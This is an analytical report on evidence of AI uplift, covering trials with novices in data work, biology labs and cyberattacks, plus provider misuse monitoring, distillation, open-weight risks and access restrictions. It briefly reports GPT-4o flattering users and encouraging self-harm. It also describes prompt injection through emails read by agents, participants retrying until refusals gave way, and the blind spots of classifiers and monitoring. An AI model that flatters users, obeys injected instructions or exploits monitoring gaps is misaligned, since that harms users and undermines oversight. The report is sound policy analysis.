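ChatGPT thus closed more than three-quarters of the gap in coding but well under half in prediction, where the consultants had to choose their own method. In the draft, Wiles and colleagues said that the ChatGPT group did as well as the data scientists on coding. In the current version, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, they conclude that the consultants did not perform as well as the data scientists.

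Even the coding result is less useful to an employer than it looks, because consultants were scored on the percentage of ten steps they got right, but needed all ten to produce the correct list of customers. Only five people with ChatGPT got all ten right within 90 minutes, and nobody without it did.

The numbers also call for caution, partly because only 487 of the nearly 1,000 consultants assigned to a group finished both tasks. In the ChatGPT group, 167 people handed in the coding task, against 133 in the control group, although the main results held after a statistical correction for unequal dropout. OpenAI's economists helped write the tasks, and one of them co-wrote the paper. ChatGPT could help with the tasks but could not solve them alone. Today's models could probably do much more of this work without help, leaving the user mainly to judge the result.

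In a newer trial, *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned access to AI among 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. On tasks deliberately set beyond the apprentices' curriculum, AI raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points. Apprentices who already knew more about AI generally gained more. The apprentices were about to qualify in IT, so the trial shows that AI can extend what people with technical training can do, but it is weaker evidence about people with no such training.

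### What remains without the tool

After the BCG tasks, both groups answered five questions on probability, coding and machine learning without ChatGPT. The group that had used ChatGPT for the tasks did no better than the other. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it. Three hours of tasks is little time to learn data science by any method, so the result doesn't rule out learning over months of use.

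Brosch and colleagues found no loss of immediate task comprehension among their apprentices, but other trials have found harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a trial with 52 software developers, AI help lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among developers who used it for explanations and did not delegate the work to it. Those developers may have been more curious to begin with, which may partly explain the exception.

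These results are compatible, because someone can understand the current task and still be less willing to struggle with the next one alone. None of the trials shows that non-specialists gain a lasting technical skill from AI-assisted work.

If people can do something only while they have a tool, whoever can withdraw the tool can also take away the ability. BCG could undo most of its consultants' gain by closing their ChatGPT accounts, but an employer can't take away what someone learned in a Python course. People who run a downloaded model can keep the abilities it gives them.

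### Whether users notice a wrong analysis

The statistics task at BCG tested whether consultants could judge faulty advice from an AI, and those with ChatGPT judged it better than those without. But the questions prompted them to look for problems. Users get no such prompt in an ordinary conversation, and a chart looks the same whether or not the analysis behind it is sound.

Using the tool also made consultants worse at judging its limits. Before and after the tasks, both groups estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group put its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did on all four problems that it could not solve. One of these was choosing the best next move in tic-tac-toe. A manager who has had good results with an assistant may therefore be less likely to question its next forecast.

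Trying to verify AI answers does not by itself prevent overconfidence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied novices who answered difficult biology questions with and without large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. About 83% of those with AI tried to verify what it told them. Yet when AI users said they were completely confident, they scored only about 45% on average. People without AI scored about 35% when they were equally sure, so both groups were badly overconfident, though AI users slightly less so. No trial cited here measured how many untrained users would catch an error planted in a routine business analysis, though such a trial would be inexpensive and useful.

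Some analyses mislead even though they contain no errors, because competent analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) cites several experiments with human researchers. In one, 29 teams analysed the same football data and disagreed about the size of an effect and whether it was statistically significant. In another, 73 teams tested the same hypothesis about social policy, and some found a positive effect while others found a negative one.

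The broken freezer shows how this happens. Suppose the grocery sold 100 tubs of ice cream a week for 11 weeks and none for the two weeks when its freezer was broken. An analyst who leaves out those two weeks will forecast 100 tubs a week, while one who includes them will forecast about 85. The higher figure better estimates how much ice cream customers want, and the lower one better estimates sales if the freezer is going to keep breaking. A manager who sees only one forecast will not know that the analyst had to choose whether to include those two weeks.

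AI analysts also disagree when given the same data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* had 150 agents each independently test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for a single investment fund. Their conclusions differed about as much as those of 164 human teams in a similar study. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) varied the underlying model and the wording of the instructions, and also found widely different results from the same data and hypothesis. Review doesn't necessarily resolve the disagreement. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer judged 86% of such analyses methodologically sound even though they disagreed. A fixed checklist of analytical choices missed about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from the agents' work, and one unlisted choice was enough to change a conclusion.

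Users can also push an analysis toward the result they favour. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents told to hold opposing prior beliefs often reported opposing conclusions from the same data, in fields from public health to political science. The paper also cites two earlier studies in which hinting at the desired answer shifted results only modestly, while explicit instructions could get an agent to inflate them. A manager who says he firmly believes in a new loyalty card before asking whether it worked may get a less reliable answer than one who only asks.

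*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on one task with one dataset and recommends running any analysis with models from at least two providers. This is good advice for a manager who can't read the code. If the answers differ, the manager knows that the result depends on a choice and can ask what it was, though answers that agree may still share a mistake.

### Identifying people from their public writing

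Using AI to identify pseudonymous writers can hurt people who never used the tool. Many people write online under a pseudonym and rely on nobody taking the trouble to work out who they are. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could do that work. Given internet access, an AI agent identified users of the technology forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic's Interviewer project from pseudonymous profiles and conversations. The paper reports that the agent had high precision, meaning it was usually right when it named someone, and that it matched work that would take a dedicated human investigator hours.

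An agent can have high precision and still identify only a small share of a group. If it names 100 of 1,000 people and is right about 90 of them, its precision is 90%, but it has exposed only 9% of the group. That low share does little to help the exposed people who suffer most, such as a whistleblower or someone hiding from a violent partner. People who are given the wrong name can be harmed too.

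Specialists set up the models in this test, and there was no control group of ordinary users, so it doesn't measure uplift. It does suggest that such an investigation now takes far less of someone's time, the main resource it requires. Lermen and colleagues conclude that obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. The company that hosts a model could refuse such requests if it recognised them, but each one involves reading public text and drawing inferences from it, which journalists and fraud investigators also do.

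### Novices in a biology laboratory

According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials of biology uplift with novices contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They also note that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, but half studied a biological science. Los Alamos National Laboratory had earlier tried a similar comparison among its own untrained employees, but only as a pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025).

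Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of the tasks, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, made up the core sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but gave them no instructions on how to do it.

The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to a group. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

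Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, this difference means very little, and two more in the AI group would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate relative to the other group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

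Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. At the low success rate they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The finding of "no significant difference" is accurate, but people who quote it as proof that AI gave no help are going well beyond the evidence.

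Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was statistically significant, though people who stay to the end of a trial may differ from those who leave. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

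Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in one statistical model to use more of the data. They estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial had started to produce too few successes, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

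The interval covers very different situations. Take 100 novices attempting a task at which 20 would succeed with the internet alone:

| True ratio | Successes with AI | What withholding AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 15 | Add 5 successes |
| 1.42 | 28 | Prevent 8 of the 28, or 30% |
| 2.62 | 52 | Prevent 32 of the 52, or 62% |

The data suggest some uplift, since the statistical model gives a probability of about 86% that the ratio is above 1, but they don't show whether restricting AI would have prevented much. The range runs from AI hindering would-be attackers, in which case withholding it would help them, to AI helping so much that withholding it would prevent most of their successes. A fivefold or tenfold effect from these AI models is unlikely, at least for people like the participants.

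That was lower than many specialists had expected. Hong and colleagues cite a companion survey in which experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, had forecast success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, so they did not expect uplift in the laboratory to translate directly into attacks. The trial itself left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one working process.

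### Why the AI did not help more

The evidence gives mixed support to the popular explanation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working with their hands. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge, and it was the one task that novices did fairly well.

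Bad advice was at least part of the problem. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, who said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice was frequent, but that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Their explanation is less reassuring than the one about tacit knowledge, because developers can correct a model's factual mistakes with better training, whereas novices can improve their manual skills only through practice.

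The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have either. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a picture may be the easiest way to ask why an experiment looks wrong. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. A determined attacker might practise for longer than eight weeks, so the trial may understate how much AI could help them.

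### Novices answering questions at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much larger uplift in work that needs no laboratory. Novices answered questions and did programming tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that number is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures).

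Novices with AI scored 27.7% on a test of practical virology problems, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison overstates how well the novices did relative to them. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%, so many novices would have done better by copying the model's answers.

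That helps explain why the two studies' results differ. Participants in Zhang's study could copy an answer into a form, but those in Hong's had to do the laboratory work themselves. A wrong answer in Zhang's study usually affected only one question, while a wrong choice of material in Hong's could block every later step. If someone has a 40% chance of getting each of three independent steps right, the chance of completing all three is only 6.4% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), close to the rate in the laboratory trial. A tool can therefore greatly improve people's answers to single questions while very few of them complete a long task.

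The studies also differ in quality. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of Zhang's question sets, alternating between working with and without AI, while 47 people with scientific backgrounds did the programming and long-form tasks, usually one each. This was not a fully randomised trial, and ten people can't represent novices in general. In one long-form task, the researchers gave both groups the most important scientific paper at the start, and those with AI did slightly worse (53.4% against 58.2%). The researchers suspect that much of AI's usual advantage comes from finding the right source, but they also accidentally left out part of that task's instructions.

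Zhang and colleagues draw a strong conclusion about safeguards from the 89.6% of participants with AI who gave no indication of difficulty getting around them. These participants may have met few refusals, or may have met some and not thought them worth mentioning. The figure is good evidence that refusals rarely dominated the novices' experience, but it doesn't show that safeguards would fail nine times out of ten when someone asks for help with a weapon.

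### Novices attempting cyberattacks

There is now a randomised trial in cyber security too, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical skills, attempted three simulated attacks of varying difficulty. Half had AI chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

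Most uplift estimates were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the share of novices who completed it by 18 percentage points and the share of technical users by 5. Almost everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most in the early steps, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped them more by giving them basic skills and the motivation to continue than by assisting with every later step. The early progress in Hong's laboratory looks similar.

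Safeguards slowed participants down here but evidently did not stop all of them. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. AI can also help non-specialists with defence. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people without security training became better at recognising intrusions in network data when they worked with a model.

The trial was out of date within weeks of its publication. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the same challenges that the human participants had been given eight hours to attempt. Using models available to the public in April 2026, it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple requests that required no meaningful security knowledge.

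Researchers operated the agents in this test, so it does not measure uplift among novices, and the targets had no defenders. But an ordinary commercial product was enough for challenges like these, which weakens the idea that a non-specialist needs an expert to build the set-up. The chatbot users had to understand each suggestion well enough to carry it out, and an agent takes over much of that work. Trials with chatbots may therefore understate what the same people could do with agents, at least in tasks done entirely on a computer.

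Trials can hardly keep up with such changes. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, a co-author of the laboratory trial says that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four leading models while it was running. He proposes a new round of trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. If a trial found dangerous uplift, the developer of a closed model could tighten its safeguards. He acknowledges that this doesn't work for irreversible releases, so for an open-weight model the trial would have to come before publication.

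## Monitoring of tools in use

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can study how people use it after release, because every request passes through those servers. It can learn things that no trial measures, such as whether anyone uses the model to hack into companies and how far they get. It can also read a great deal of users' material that it has no good reason to see.

### What a provider can see

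Even without reading any conversations, a provider has account records, which usually include an email address, a payment card and the internet addresses that requests come from. These records show which accounts belong together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. The company traced them to particular researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The same records link a named person to everything they have asked, and they can point to the wrong person. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign using stolen API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use Claude, so the requests seemed to come from the customers.

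Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as the resale of access or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Most users therefore don't have to show a passport. People flagged by mistake must hand over their documents or lose the account, and a whistleblower who writes under a pseudonym may prefer to lose it.

The next step is automatic classification, in which a program called a classifier scores requests and answers for signs of misuse and can block an answer before the user sees it. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed research that could make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily. To catch such a request, the software has to process everyone's conversations. Most people would probably mind that less than having a stranger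 read them, but a mistaken flag can also lead to a stranger reading the conversation.

Classifiers examine text, so they can miss misuse that isn't visible in the text. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, and at least 25,000 real people talked to them during two weeks in April 2026. Anthropic found that the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product and that the deception was not visible in any exchange. The harm came from the studio promising customers, outside these exchanges, that they were talking to humans.

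A provider can look for wider patterns without reading individual conversations. Software removes names, summarises each conversation and groups similar ones, and staff see only groups above a minimum size. Handa and colleagues' study of Claude conversations used such a system. Staff might learn that 40,000 conversations in a week concerned sales forecasts, but not which shops they came from. The loss of privacy is small, though a very specific group could still identify a single company. The minimum size also hides rare misuse. If staff see only groups of at least 1,000 conversations, they will not see ten people asking about nerve agents.

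Suspicious cases go to human reviewers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, outside partners and public information as the sources of its cases. For example, a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led the company to an account producing pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Human review is the most intrusive form of monitoring, because a stranger reads what the user wrote, and it also affects people who have done nothing dangerous. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

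Some business customers have an agreement that the provider will keep none of their data after answering a request. This helps customers such as law firms protect confidential files, but it leaves investigators with no content to review. The chikungunya request came through a platform for researchers that, according to Anthropic, used such an agreement to hide content. Anthropic now argues that offering advanced biology capabilities safely will require retaining some data. That would make misuse easier to find, but every honest laboratory using the service would have to trust the provider with unpublished work.

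Banning an account does not necessarily keep its user out. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the research platform in May, but the operator returned within days. To recognise banned users who return, a provider has to store information that identifies people who are no longer its customers. Someone banned by mistake loses their past conversations and perhaps a tool they need for work.

Finally, the provider can share what it finds. Anthropic says it does so with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", and in the dating-app case it alerted other AI companies whose models the studio was also using. Sharing helps because a banned user can switch to another provider. But it also gives a person's data to organisations they never chose to deal with, and one company's error can affect how the others treat that person. Unless the law requires disclosure, the provider decides when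 sharing is appropriate.

### Why rare misuse is hard to find

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users, about as many as OpenAI claims for ChatGPT, and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is seriously malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 1,188 malicious users and about 1.2 million innocent ones. Only about one in a thousand flagged users would be malicious, even though the detector classifies about 99.9% of users correctly.

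The provider can't reasonably ban all of them. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each, they would need 200,000 hours, or about 110 people working full-time for a year, and nearly all the conversations they read would be innocent.

A second check helps, but how much depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

| Method | Malicious users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Malicious share of those flagged |
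|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, all users | 1,188 | 1.2 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| A second detector, equally good, with unrelated mistakes | 1,176 | 1,200 | About 1 in 2 |
| A second detector that wrongly confirms a tenth of the first one's mistakes | 1,176 | 120,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| One detector, 1 million vetted users | 119 | 1,000 | About 1 in 9 |

The second row is too optimistic for most pairs of detectors. If one program wrongly flags a chemistry teacher's question about poisons, another that reads the same question probably will too. A check that uses different information, such as payment records, is closer to independent but intrudes further on privacy.

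For the last row, suppose the provider reserves a dangerous capability for a million vetted users, and the vetting turns away nine in ten of the 1,200 malicious applicants. The other 120 get in, and the detector catches 119 of them. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but it now screens a million people instead of 1.2 billion, so it wrongly flags far fewer. Restricting access works only if ordinary accounts really lack the capability and the people turned away can't get it elsewhere. The vetting will also turn away some honest people, such as a chemist with no employer to vouch for her.

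The example assumes that the detector has only one chance to catch each user. It has many chances to catch someone who attacks companies every day for a month, so a provider can wait until it has enough evidence. Someone who needs only a single answer may leave almost no evidence.

### What the misuse reports show

Much of the public evidence on misuse comes from the providers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) contains the clearest case of a person with little skill causing harm that normally requires it. A criminal with "only basic coding skills" was selling AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The report also describes a large extortion operation that used the programming agent Claude Code.

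The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases support a narrower conclusion than the hacking section's opening claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers.

| Who used Claude | Evidence about their skill | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| A lone French-speaking activist | Built search and attack tools with Claude; earlier training unclear | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 entered |
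| A group in Changsha, China | Two were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company | About 50 organisations targeted |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang | Practised criminals | Data from about 200 client organisations in one breach, and from thousands in another |
| Suspected Russian spies | Professionals | More than 20 organisations targeted |
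| The dating-app studio | Software developers | At least 25,000 people in two weeks |

None of these people was clearly a beginner, but they did a lot for such a small number of people. The activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a single campaign-management platform, then built a search engine containing tens of millions of rows of leaked data. Anyone could use it to look up people linked to the political movement the activist was attacking. Anthropic believes that work on this scale would until recently have needed a team. That is good evidence that AI saves attackers labour, but it doesn't show that a non-specialist such as a shop manager could do the same.

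*What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) compares 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled people used about 16 distinct attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a surprisingly small difference. Two-thirds of the accounts were used to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software, while only 54 were used to move deeper into a network that the attacker had already entered. Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second.

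Attackers can use a technique without succeeding, and a novice could ask Claude for help with 16 techniques and fail at all of them, as most people in the controlled trials failed at the harder attacks. The 832 accounts include only those with enough detail to analyse, and busy attackers leave more detail than people who give up after an hour. Anthropic found the accounts through its automatic safeguards and investigations, so the sample depends on what these were set up to find. If a provider catches 100 attackers one year and 200 the next, the increase may come from more misuse or better detection.

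Providers can count only the misuse they detect, and they publish only some of it. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A company that publishes nothing can look safer than one that publishes a long report. The cases also have no control group, so nobody knows what the activist would have achieved with a search engine and more time.

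A large operation may also do little harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified attracted hardly any readers. Anthropic can't see what happens to such material once it leaves Claude, so it relies on journalists and other companies to find out. The reports are strong evidence that certain kinds of misuse occur, but they can't be used to determine how common misuse is or whether it is rising.

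### Distillation as a leak

Developers also monitor use to protect their models from distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can do it without permission by sending millions of requests to a closed model and training on the answers. If the competitor then publishes its own model's weights, anyone can download for free part of a capability that the first developer had kept on its servers, and the preparation window gets shorter.

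In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a programmer. Anthropic said it detected the campaigns because hundreds of accounts repeated similar requests for the same narrow abilities. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

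None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation, but their silence proves nothing. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attribution because most of the evidence is in its private logs. Anthropic also competes with these companies and used the announcement to argue for controls on chip exports. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar claim to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that DeepSeek employees had got round its restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. OpenAI is also a competitor, but its logs are separate from Anthropic's.

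By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total for all three companies. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but the bans and publicity of February had not stopped the practice.

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude and keeping the answers for training. It counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests from Moonshot in ten days. If this is right, people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi were using Claude, without having agreed to either company's handling of their data. Anthropic's investigators could see what these people had typed, which in some cases included passwords for company systems. Users of an online tool may therefore not know which company is monitoring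 their use.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited "early evidence" that stronger defences cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%. The defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers and which is more valuable for training than the answers alone. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic limits how reasoning data can move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and bans, limits or charges accounts that persist.

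The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts and that the system wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. At that rate, a customer whose software sends 100,000 legitimate requests a day might have up to 100 of them blocked. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic has charged for some kinds of blocked requests since 24 September, so the customer might have to pay for them. Anthropic also says it has turned away significant revenue from distillers.

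If a cut of 90% to 99% applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would still remain. The lower figure is ten times what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, and the higher one is close to the total it attributed to all three companies that month. Anthropic can also measure only the extraction it recognises, so a campaign that resembled ordinary use would go uncounted and make the cut look larger than it was. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat the new defences.

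One company's defences can also lead distillers to use another company's models. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy the hacking ability of its Fable model before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked it about Anthropic's October claims. Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from distillation, since the company also built its own practice problems from public data on security flaws. LawAI, which publishes legal analysis of AI, considers a trade-secret claim over distillation very unlikely to succeed under current law, although the use of false identities might support a different claim.

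Distillers are easier to catch than most dangerous users because they need enormous numbers of answers, while a poisoner may need only one. Success against distillation is therefore little reason to expect similar success against rare misuse.

### Models and agents that no provider sees

None of this applies when a manager runs an open-weight model on a laptop. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that people have already altered thousands of published text models for that purpose.

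Internet scans can find some self-hosted models. A program contacts many internet addresses and counts the computers that respond like software for running models. Like a download total, this count is a poor measure of the number of users. A home computer whose address changes every week could appear ten times in a ten-week scan, while a university server with 5,000 users would appear once. Scans mostly find models that their owners have left open to strangers, often by accident, so the scans are more useful for warning those owners than for measuring use. They also can't show what people ask the models to do.

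Personal agents add a different problem, because the model's provider may see only part of what they do, or none of it. OpenClaw is a free program that turns a language model into an agent on the user's own computer, with access to files, messages and online accounts. A manager might install it to sort email and answer suppliers. If it uses a hosted model, the provider sees the text that passes through the model but may not know which accounts the agent can open or whether the manager approved an action. If it uses a downloaded model, no model provider sees any of the agent's activity.

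The manager is more likely to be a victim here than an attacker. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. Anthropic lists such attacks on OpenClaw installations among the methods of opportunistic criminals. Software professionals would probably give such an agent a separate account with few permissions, but a person who installed it by following a guide may have given it their main email account and the company's bank login.

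iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones in tests by the safety company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These are the best and worst results, so the typical gap is smaller. Someone who runs an open-weight model locally for privacy may therefore have an agent that is easier to trick into giving away private data.

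Cheap hosted models carry their own privacy risk. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Xiaomi saved its customers' sessions, many of them run through OpenClaw and similar programs, and replayed them to Claude to produce training data. The sessions contained names, contact details and company information from hundreds of people.

### Substitutes for a provider's view

Researchers have proposed monitoring the sites where people share open-weight models. The operator of a model hub can see which models people upload and how often others download them. Many people who remove a model's safeguards publish the result openly, so researchers have been able to count thousands of altered models. To find altered models that aren't labeled as such, the UK AI Security Institute suggests tracing a model's ancestry from its weights or marking the weights before release. It compares these methods to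 fingerprinting, which is useful even though a careful person can defeat it. In its view, the main obstacle is getting the sites to adopt these methods.

The evidence for this is weak. The institute's ratings of such measures are its researchers' best guesses, and even a hub that traces every upload can't track what happens after a download. It could ask downloaders to identify themselves and so build a list of who has a given model. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when *Open Technical Problems* appeared, so almost everyone on the list would have harmless purposes. The list would also omit anyone who downloaded a copy from another site.

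Companies that rent out computing power can see more, at least for the largest models, which few people can run at home. A company that offers an open-weight model as a service can check accounts, classify requests and ban users, as OpenAI does. A company that only rents out machines knows who pays and how much computing they use, but usually not what they use it for. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used ten rented Amazon machines to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in them. Amazon could hardly have distinguished this from legitimate security research from billing records alone.

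There is some evidence that such companies can help once someone tells them what to look for. Anthropic worked with partners to take down the networks that had relayed the virus researchers' requests. But the more records intermediaries keep, the more there is to steal or sell. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer SenseTime bought transcripts of people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries. A rule requiring every host to store conversations would create many more such collections.

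Incident monitoring starts from the harm and works backwards. It needs no access to anyone's conversations with an AI, and it works whether the attacker used a closed model, a downloaded one or none. In July 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on the theft of data through hotel wifi, a method that Anthropic separately found Russian spies using Claude to help carry out. Evidence from victims can thus reveal how an attack worked even when it doesn't show the AI's part in it. It rarely reveals which model an attacker used, so it can't easily show whether a particular release made things worse. It also comes too late for the first victims, a delay that is tolerable for fraud but makes incident monitoring useless against an engineered virus.

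Another substitute is to monitor a model before its weights are public. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own servers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives GPT-4o as an example of what this can catch. After OpenAI updated the model in April 2025, outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. If the weights had been public, OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn copies that people had already downloaded. A trial period like this is good at finding faults that many users run into, but much worse at finding malicious users, who can wait for the weights.

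## Three attempts to restrict access

A developer or government that learns of a danger still needs a way to act on it. In 2026 the US government and two American developers tried to restrict access to advanced AI in three ways. The government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI gave their best hacking models only to defenders they had vetted. The government also restricted Chinese developers' rental of advanced chips in data centres outside China.

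Case reports are good evidence that access can be restricted, and of how quickly a restriction takes effect and whom it affects. They can't show what would have happened without the restriction, for example if the government had not acted against Anthropic in June 2026. If no major attack happens while a model is switched off, the order may have prevented one, or nobody may have been planning one.

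### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted organisations. CyberScoop reported that an older Claude Opus model would answer in place of Fable 5 on certain topics in areas like cybersecurity and biology. The government intervened three days after the release.

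| Date in 2026 | Event |
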